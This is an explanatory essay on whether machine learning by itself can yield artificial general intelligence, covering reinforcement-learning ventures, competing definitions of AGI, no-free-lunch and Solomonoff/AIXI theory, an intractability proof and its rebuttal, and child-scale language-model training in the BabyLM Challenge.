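# Can Learning Alone Produce Artificial General Intelligence, and Is Progress Towards It One-Way?

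## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including ones new to it. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of it people would have to build by hand. One camp expects a machine that learns from its own experience to reach human ability and then surpass it. The other holds that learning needs things it cannot supply itself, such as starting assumptions, a goal, a reliable check on its answers and contact with the world.

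The first camp is now well funded. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Silver's method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that no other method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. Richard Sutton, who helped to pioneer RL, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed.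 They explain their plan in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that also backs Silver.

On the sceptical side, Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists what people and the machine each contribute to a language model. The list for people has seventeen entries, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the choice of problems, the measures of progress and the prompt. The machine's list has one, the adjustment of parameters. The difference in length proves little, since adjusting parameters means setting hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody could set by hand. Roitblat's point that people choose the problem and decide what counts as solving it is harder to answer.

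Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a similar complaint in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that current systems have "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect the data, design each training stage and rebuild the model when conditions change. They propose a machine that does more of this itself. Sutton and Silver would agree with much of this. Both camps think today's language models depend too much on people, but they disagree about whether more learning would solve the problem. Many researchers reject this criticism. The Decoder notes that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to improve a great deal. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, finds little hard evidence that making models larger will soon stop working.

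### How a machine learns

A learning program contains numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Learning means changing those numbers to reduce an error or increase a reward. For example, suppose a program multiplies its input by a single parameter, $w$, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the program answers 2, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error at that point as −16, so a small increase in $w$ will reduce the error. Increasing $w$ by 0.05 times the size of the slope, or 0.8, changes the answer to 3.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ close to 3. This procedure is called gradient descent, and large models use versions of it on all their parameters at once.

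The main kinds of training differ in where the signal comes from. In supervised learning a person supplies the right answer for each example, say the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In self-supervised learning the answer comes out of the data: the procedure hides the next word of a sentence and scores the program's guess against it. Both fit one formula, a simpler form of the one that Dupoux and colleagues give for learning by observation. The learner looks for the parameters $w$ that make this average as small as possible:

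$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{error}\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the parameters, $f_w$ for the program, and $N$ for the number of examples. Each example has an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, and the error measures how far the program's output is from the target. The formula takes as given both the data and the rule that splits each piece of data into an input and a target. People choose both, usually with considerable skill.

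Reinforcement learning has no targets. At each step $t$ the learner takes an action, receives a reward $r_t$, and finds itself in a new situation. It tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that on average makes this total as large as possible:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its value. The formula doesn't specify what the rewards are. In Kahn's plain-language account, the person training the model sets them. Some systems generate rewards internally, for instance for reaching unfamiliar situations, but a designer has usually written the formula for unfamiliarity.

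Developers of a current language model use several of these methods in turn. In pre-training, the model learns by self-supervision to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. Developers then adjust it with feedback from people and, increasingly, from other AI systems, and apply reinforcement learning on particular tasks, many of which have answers that a program can check. After that they normally freeze the parameters, also called weights, so conversations with users don't change the model, however many people use it. When Sutton's interviewers objected that assistants remember things about their users, he answered that "the weights never change". Such memories are typically notes that the software gives the model as text.

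### What would count as general intelligence

The definition of AGI at the head of this section is one of many, and the choice matters more than it may seem to. A work-based definition appears in surveys of AI researchers under the name of high-level machine intelligence: the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports the median forecast for it as 2047. Full automation of labour sounds like nearly the same thing, yet the experts gave it even odds only by 2116. (They answered in 2023, so the dates are of less interest now than the gap between them.)

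Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, rather than in economic terms. They use a standard psychological theory of human cognition to score models on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though later models have overtaken both. These totals are less telling than the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

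Suppose a language model does office work superbly but retains nothing from one session to the next. It can never score above 90% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the remaining 10% is for a kind of learning it lacks, so by their definition it is not an AGI. The work-based definition doesn't separately require memory, so a clerk's job counts as done if the model, with a file of notes, does it better and for less money. A system with full marks on the ten abilities might still fail the work-based definition because it costs more than the people it would replace, or because it can't lay bricks, a skill Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. Whether a frozen model could ever be an AGI therefore depends partly on the definition.

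Aguilera Briones ran a broader version of this comparison. He took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the work-based family was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so his results are illustrative and need checking by others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects any comparison with people, arguing that human cognition is not general either. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. That would measure learning itself, but leave open how a machine becomes good at it.

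Superintelligence means a system that clearly exceeds the best people, or large organisations of people, across the same range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar at the high end of this definition. It requires a system to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. It defines AGI as a system that roughly matches a median person on most cognitive tasks. A program that surpasses everyone only at Go is neither AGI nor superintelligence.

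### Three senses of "learning alone"

People who say that a machine could get there by learning alone may mean any of three things:

- *Learning without built-in knowledge*: people write no facts or rules about the domain into the system.
- *Learning without human data*: the system trains on no text, games or demonstrations made by people.
- *Learning without human direction*: people choose neither the tasks, nor the rewards, nor the training environment.

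A program that learns noughts and crosses shows how far these can come apart. Let it keep a table with one number for each of the 5,478 positions that can arise, as an estimate of its chance of winning from there. Finished games count 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and a half for a draw, and every other entry starts at a half. The program plays against a copy of itself, usually moving to the position with the highest number and now and then trying something else. After each move it shifts the number for the earlier position, $V(s)$, a little way towards the number for the next one, $V(s')$:

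$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value of a position that leads straight to a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The value of the preceding position rises slightly in later games, and over many thousands of games the effect of wins and losses spreads back to the opening moves.

Nobody has told this program to take the centre or block a row, and it has seen no human play. If separate software enforces the rules and reports the result, the learner has no knowledge of the game written into it. If a programmer then tells it to treat rotated and mirrored boards as the same position, the table shrinks to 765 entries and learning speeds up, but the programmer has supplied a fact about the game. Another programmer might drop self-play and train the program to predict moves from records of human games. That version needs no facts about the board, but it depends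 on many people having already played the game.

| Version of the program | No built-in knowledge | No human data | No human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays itself, sees only the board and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plays itself, has the symmetries written in | No | Yes | No |
| Predicts moves from human games | Yes | No | No |

The last column is the same throughout. A person chose noughts and crosses, set the value of a win at 1, and supplied the opponent. Even the "Yes" entries in the first column are generous, because a person also chose to use a table with one entry per position for the learning.

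The companies' claims look more modest when sorted this way. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a system that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. They promise to do without human data, but not without a person who sets the reward. People likewise chose chess and Go for DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned both by playing itself. Sutton does not insist that a system start without knowledge. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends".

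He and Javed object to depending on people to keep the process going. Javed asks who would produce the artificial training data now in fashion at the large AI companies if all their engineers went on holiday. He gives the example of a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Somebody would first have to work out what data such a drone needs, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could do without the expert. One of the interviewers replied that some self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it took to build the simulator and to correct it each time it failed to match the real road. His objection is to people directing the learning, so it would apply even to a car trained without any examples of human driving.

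### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing proposed something like this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the first program would be easy to write. He left open whether this "child machine" should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in. He thought that rewards and punishments could be at best a part of the teaching. The machine would learn under instruction from a teacher, who would judge its progress and alter its design when it did badly.

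Peter Voss gave the teacher a smaller role. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described AGI as a system that acquires a very wide range of knowledge and skills autonomously and improves its own cognitive ability "through self-directed learning". On this account, a system with many skills is not generally intelligent unless it can acquire new ones. When people choose and format what a program sees, Voss wrote, the additional intelligence "resides in the human, not the software", so an AGI would have to decide for itself where to look and how closely. Yet he too began with a "seed", a small set of carefully designed basic abilities, and he allowed that some goals might be hard-wired or come from outside. He also judged the hardware of 2002 adequate for AGI, which nobody has since shown.

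### Sufficiency and direction

The boldest claim that learning is sufficient is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that the pursuit of reward could produce every ability that people associate with intelligence. Anyone who disagrees has to identify something that a learner could not acquire by learning, not just list what present systems lack. Whether learning is sufficient may well depend on which of the three senses is meant, since a machine might manage without human games and still need a human-made goal.

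The other question is whether progress runs one way. This view combines four claims: that progress can be measured on a single scale, that it suffers no lasting stall or reversal, that the methods stay the same throughout, and that it ends in general intelligence. The two questions can have different answers. Learning might be sufficient in principle while the field gets stuck for decades because it lacks the right algorithm. Or AI might advance steadily to human level with people supplying goals and checks the whole way. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, rejects the claim that the methods stay the same. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says that the field is now back to research, "just with big computers".

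## What mathematics says about learning from nothing

The noughts-and-crosses program keeps a separate table entry for each position, so it learns nothing about a position it has never reached. This hardly matters in such a small game, because the program can visit every position. Chess has far too many positions for that, so a chess program must judge new positions by their similarity to old ones, and something must determine which similarities count. Researchers call this an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. No learner can generalise without one, but people disagree about how strong it must be and whether humans have to supply it.

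### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the best-known theorem on the subject, one of a family of results called "no free lunch" theorems. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose that mushrooms differ only in whether they are red, spotted, or tall, which makes eight kinds. A learner finds out whether each of five kinds is poisonous and has to guess whether each of the other three is.

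| Red | Spotted | Tall | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill the three gaps, and all eight agree with the five known cases. Most people would guess that the red ones are poisonous and fill the gaps with no, yes, yes. If all eight ways are equally likely, that guess gets three right in one of them, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. That averages 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. Every other guess has the same tally, and so does tossing a coin.

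For yes-or-no labels without errors, the general result is

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{error}(h, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $F$ is the set of all labellings that agree with the training data, $h$ is the learner's set of guesses, and the error is the share of unseen cases that $h$ gets wrong. The equation holds for every $h$, so a more sophisticated learning method does not change the average error.

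A single artificial neuron shows how a bias gets round this, and how it limits what can be learned. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "poisonous" if the total exceeds a threshold. No matter what its weights are, a neuron that fits the five known mushrooms can fill the gaps in only five of the eight ways. For instance, it cannot classify the tall spotted mushroom that isn't red as poisonous and the short spotted red one as safe. For the tall spotted mushroom to be classified as poisonous, the weights of "spotted" and "tall" must together exceed a threshold that neither exceeds alone, so "spotted" must have a positive weight. The weight of "red" exceeds the threshold by itself, so adding the positive weight of "spotted" keeps the total above it, and the short spotted red mushroom is classified as poisonous too.

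If the truth is equally likely to be any of those five, a majority vote among them again gives no, yes, yes, and on average it gets 67% of the unseen mushrooms right. If the truth is one of the three patterns the neuron cannot represent, the same guess gets 22% right. The average over all eight is still 50%. The neuron's bias comes from adding up its inputs, not from any information about mushrooms, and it helps only in a world where adding up happens to work.

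So a learner needs some inductive bias to generalise, but no bias helps in every possible world. The theorem does not rule out learning or require an expert to write rules for each subject, because a bias can be as general as the neuron's.

### A preference for simple explanations

Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept Wolpert's proof but doubt that it restricts machine learning in practice. They measure the simplicity of a piece of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Most strings are like the coin tosses. Fewer than one in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there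 are far fewer short programs than strings. An average over all labellings is therefore an average over cases that are almost all noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are different, because photographs and sentences are full of regularities and highly complex data are extremely uncommon in practice. Wherever the data are simple, a general preference for simple labellings is enough for learning. They also think that neural networks have biases that match real problems well. If they are right, the inductive bias that the theorem requires could be weak and general, containing no facts about any particular subject.

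The claim that networks match the world is empirical, though, and engineers have spent decades keeping the designs that worked on problems people care about and dropping the rest. The fit between today's networks and those problems is therefore good evidence that a fairly general bias can work on many problems, but weaker evidence that a machine could have found that bias without human help.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out what a learner would do if it had a preference for simplicity and almost nothing else. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program begins with a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. The learner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far, and the weight that the data $x$ retain is

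$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is a general-purpose computer, $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$, and $|p|$ is its length. (The programs come in a format in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) To predict the next bit, the learner compares the weight of the surviving programs that print a 0 next with the weight of those that print a 1.

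If the data contain no randomness and a program of length $L$ generates them, a learner that always predicts the bit with more weight behind it will make at most $L$ mistakes. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted wrongly, which hold at least half of the remaining weight, so after $m$ mistakes the surviving programs have a total weight of at most $2^{-m}$. The program that generates the data is never eliminated and has a weight of $2^{-L}$, so $m$ cannot exceed $L$. For example, if a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data never end.

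But no computer can carry out the method. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can get closer to the sum's true value by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell in general how close it has come. The search is also impractically slow. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and a machine that started a billion billion of them every second would need about 80,000 years to start them all.

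The method also requires somebody to make an arbitrary choice of programming language, which affects the length of each program. A language might have a single word for "red, unless both spotted and tall", and in that language the plain rule "red" could take longer to write. Genewein and colleagues explain that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant in the long run, because a translator of fixed length can turn any program in one language into a program in another. A translator of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 to the limit on mistakes. That is negligible over an endless stream of data, but it could outweigh the evidence from five mushrooms, so the choice of language is also an inductive bias.

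### AIXI, an ideal learner

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's learner, which only predicts, to one that also acts. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner in an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, each with a computable rule for giving rewards, and it gives simpler ones more weight, as Solomonoff did. After each observation, it updates the weights and then plans ahead across all the environments that remain possible.

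AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because its planning accounts for the fact that pulling an unfamiliar lever, even at a small loss now, could lead to more reward later. Once its uncertainty about the environment is low enough, it stops experimenting, unlike a system that receives a bonus for novelty.

Hutter and Shane Legg turned the idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is

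$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect there. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, are careful about what this means: no agent has a higher expected reward on this weighted average, but in a particular environment another agent may well do better.

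AIXI does not succeed in every environment. Suppose an environment begins with two doors, one leading to steady reward and the other to a room with no reward and no way out. If nothing distinguishes the doors, even an ideal learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, nothing it learns afterwards can help it.

AIXI comes closer than any real machine to learning alone, in the three senses of the term. It starts with no facts about any domain and needs no human data. But it assumes that the world is computable and that simpler worlds are more likely. Someone must also choose the discount factor and, in any real machine, the rewards.

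Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is uncomputable. Because it considers only computable environments, it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another copy of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension of the theory in which agents can reason about others like themselves. They also describe algorithms that approach AIXI as they get more computing power, though the simplest need enormous increases in power for small improvements. AIXI shows that general learning from a weak bias makes mathematical sense, but it doesn't give engineers a practical way to build it.

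### The argument that human-like AI is intractable

A task may be possible in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, $n$. A problem of size 100 takes a million steps if the time grows as $n^3$, but about $10^{30}$ steps if it grows as $2^n$.

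van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples at will from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation, $s$, with something a person might do in it, $b$. The engineer enjoys conditions that no real laboratory has:

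- The data contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias.
- Any learning method will do, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- Human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person does exist.

The engineer must find a program $A$, no longer than $K$ bits, for which

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

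In this formula, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the set of those that a person might show in situation $s$. The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. The size $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin over chance. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Dr Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability that obeys the same rule. If people might do two of eight possible things, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that managed 26% could be good enough.

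The proof that even this is too hard relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets inputs labelled yes or no, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver must decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, so it is intractable if a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept is true.

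Now suppose that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem exists. We could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If the best program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, there is almost certainly none. This procedure would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no fast solution, so a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem cannot exist.

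van Rooij and colleagues published this in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, a peer-reviewed journal, and they draw strong conclusions from it. Any system that people build in the next few decades will, they write, be at best a "decoy" that differs from a human mind in exponentially many situations. Dividing the work up cannot help, because if engineers could build each ability separately and then combine them, they would have a fast method for the whole. Where a current system looks human-like, the explanation is that nobody has tested it hard enough.

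That last claim is hard to reconcile with how little the theorem requires. Software that suggests the next word in a text message already does much better than picking words at random. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations, and say the difficulty lies in scaling up. But a theorem about how the work grows with the size of the problem does not establish the size at which it becomes impractical, so it cannot by itself show that a particular system has failed.

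### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. The description of Dr Ingenia's task uses $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof uses it for any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the learning method works on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that could learn only human behaviour might fail on those examples, and then there would be no contradiction.

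Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step of the mathematics applies unchanged, so learning to classify those photographs should be intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. For anyone who suspects that the network only seemed to succeed, he points out that the same proof would also imply the intractability of an undoubtedly easy task, telling whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

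No fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. Cryptography depends on patterns that are easy to produce but hard to learn. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples give no practical help in predicting the next output. Human behaviour may contain no patterns this hard to learn. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable distributions of moves.

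The proof might be repairable, because people can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, perhaps including some whose results no learner could predict from examples. Guerzhoy considers this repair but doubts it would work. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner must predict messages encrypted with a secret key. He adds that a successful proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and address the possibility that some learner has a bias well suited to that behaviour.

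Children pose a difficulty for the theorem that neither side discusses at length. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then every child is a physical learning process that arrives at human behaviour in about twenty years. Children may owe much of this to evolved structure, but the theorem is supposed to exclude every feasible method, including those with the right structure built in, and a child appears to be such a method.

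Guerzhoy's objection to the proof as it stands looks decisive. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour cannot be learned in a feasible time, not that it can be. He and his opponents agree that no proof shows that AGI is inevitable.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) make a different kind of impossibility argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that no computer will have human intelligence, whatever it learns from. Their reasons are that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for the model to do the same work inside a computer. In an endorsement of the book, Walid Saba of Northeastern University called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

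The weather and national economies are complex systems, in which many parts affect one another and small differences grow. Some complex systems also change how they behave over time, so records of the past are not a fair sample of the future. A program that learns from those records may go badly wrong when the system changes.

The main reply is that the argument also needs the premise that a machine can match what people do only by modelling the system that does it in people. Chess counts against this premise, because chess programs have beaten grandmasters since the 1990s by quite different means, and nobody has a mathematical model of a grandmaster's brain. Language was supposed to be harder, but language models now write fluent prose although nobody has a mathematical model of a writer. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that fluent prose is far short of general intelligence. That may be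 so, but they would then have to identify the missing ability, and pointing to complexity is not enough to do that.

A stronger form of their second premise would be that no computer could simulate a brain, even with unlimited time and memory. This would contradict the widely accepted conjecture that a computer can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. The conjecture is open to dispute. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. If he were right, AIXI's guarantee would fail too, since the guarantee covers only computable worlds.

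The point about change is harder to dismiss. It applies to any learner that stops training while the world keeps changing, but it isn't an objection to learning itself.

### Worst cases and real cases

Wolpert's theorem is about an average over all labellings, and the intractability proof is about the worst distribution a learner might meet. Neither deals with the particular regularities of the real world. Guerzhoy illustrates this with a standard logic puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a long list of conditions all hold. The puzzle is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists if each condition involves no more than two variables. Proving that a problem is hard in general therefore leaves open whether a given instance is hard. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that complexity theory would limit a superintelligence, but that approximate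 methods often do far better in practice than the worst case suggests.

The favourable theorems have a similar gap. Solomonoff's limit on mistakes applies to a method that no computer can run, so it guarantees nothing about a real trained network. Genewein and colleagues see data compression as a partial link between the two. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, that word can be stored in one bit, while a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Pre-training adjusts a language model to reduce the total number of bits, so it favours short descriptions of the training text, much as Solomonoff's learner favours short programs. On this view, a large enough model with planning added would roughly approximate AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive, and they note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning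 and robust planning.

No theorem can settle whether the actual world suits any particular learner. Guerzhoy draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that logic cannot guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Guerzhoy writes that if machines can learn from experience, that is a contingent fact about the universe, and anyone who claims they can't must also offer evidence about the universe. He accepts that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for AGI. Humans evidently have an inductive bias that works for them, and how much of it is present at birth is an empirical question.

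## What people start with, and how little data they need

A learner with stronger starting assumptions needs less experience, if those assumptions are right. The amount of experience people need is therefore a clue to how much they start with. Sample efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and by most measures people are much more sample-efficient than machines.

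The usual comparison is between the number of words children hear and the number language models train on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that large language models train on between 1 and 10 trillion. At 7 million words a year, a person would take about 1.4 million years to hear 10 trillion.

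People also learn to drive in far fewer miles than self-driving cars have covered. A reporter for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The learner driver had spent about sixteen years seeing, moving about and riding in cars, and a child sees and touches many of the things that words refer to. A language model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law and chemistry, and Waymo's cars may have needed far fewer miles to learn than they have driven. But even if these corrections shrink the gap a thousandfold, people still need less data.

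Developers can make up for low sample efficiency where data are plentiful, as with written text. But many skills leave few records. Hardly any psychotherapy transcripts are public, for example, so a system that needed a million of them could not learn psychotherapy that way.

### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, university and industry researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The limit is 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply training text, including conversations with children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

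The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model earns a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key nearly 90% of the time.

The first winners did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, but Warstadt and colleagues report that this mostly didn't help. Changing the network's design or the training task helped more. The early rules let a model train on the same text any number of times, though no child can replay speech that way. From 2025 the organisers capped this at roughly ten passes through the text.

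*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models limited to 100 million words of training text matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but fell short of both Llama and people on tests of comprehension. No entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline.

The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. The round's results so far come from the public leaderboard and from entrants' own papers. On 6 May the best English model in the Strict track scored 80.75% on BLiMP, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading Strict-Small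 models as of 8 September, with its own model first. The ten scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, and between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5%.

*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the leading multilingual entry at the time of its submission, which gained 11 points over its baseline. Part of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise the English text and translate it into the other two languages. The small model stayed within its word limit, but the large model had been trained on far more text than any child encounters, so some of the small model's efficiency depended on that extra data.

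Feng and colleagues trained language models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard at home, recorded by cameras the children wore. They trained separate models on the speech of each of 20 families. A standard model scored 55% on a simple grammar test when trained on an average family's 142,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 67% when trained on all 2.8 million tokens together. On basic knowledge of the world, it scored 50%, which is chance, however much data it was trained on.

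Learning grammar, then, seems to take fewer words than learning about the world. This is not very surprising, because every sentence is an example of grammar, but a sentence contains little information about how a dropped cup behaves. Children can also learn about the cup by handling it.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known explanation for children's speed is that they are born with some of the answer. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that what children hear is too thin to account for what they come to know, a claim now called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. In outline it runs:

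1. The sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars.
2. Children reliably arrive at the same kinds of rules within a few years, with little correction.
3. A learner with no built-in constraints on grammar would not do this from the same sentences.
4. Children must therefore be born with constraints that are specific to language, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

The standard example is the English yes-or-no question. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. The rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, which requires the child to treat the sentence as a structure with parts inside parts. A child who instead learned to move the first "is" would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Sentences that would distinguish the two rules are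 rare in speech to children, though researchers disagree about how rare.

Large language models form such questions correctly without being given rules of grammar. That refutes any version of the third premise that leaves out the amount of data. The BabyLM models, which are trained on at most 100 million words, test the version that includes it, and they do badly. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the results of nine studies. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 86% on BLiMP, close to an individual person's score. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test built around the constructions that matter to Chomsky's argument. Models did little better than chance at forming questions, and more text within that limit didn't help. Children form these questions correctly by about age five, after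 some 50 million words.

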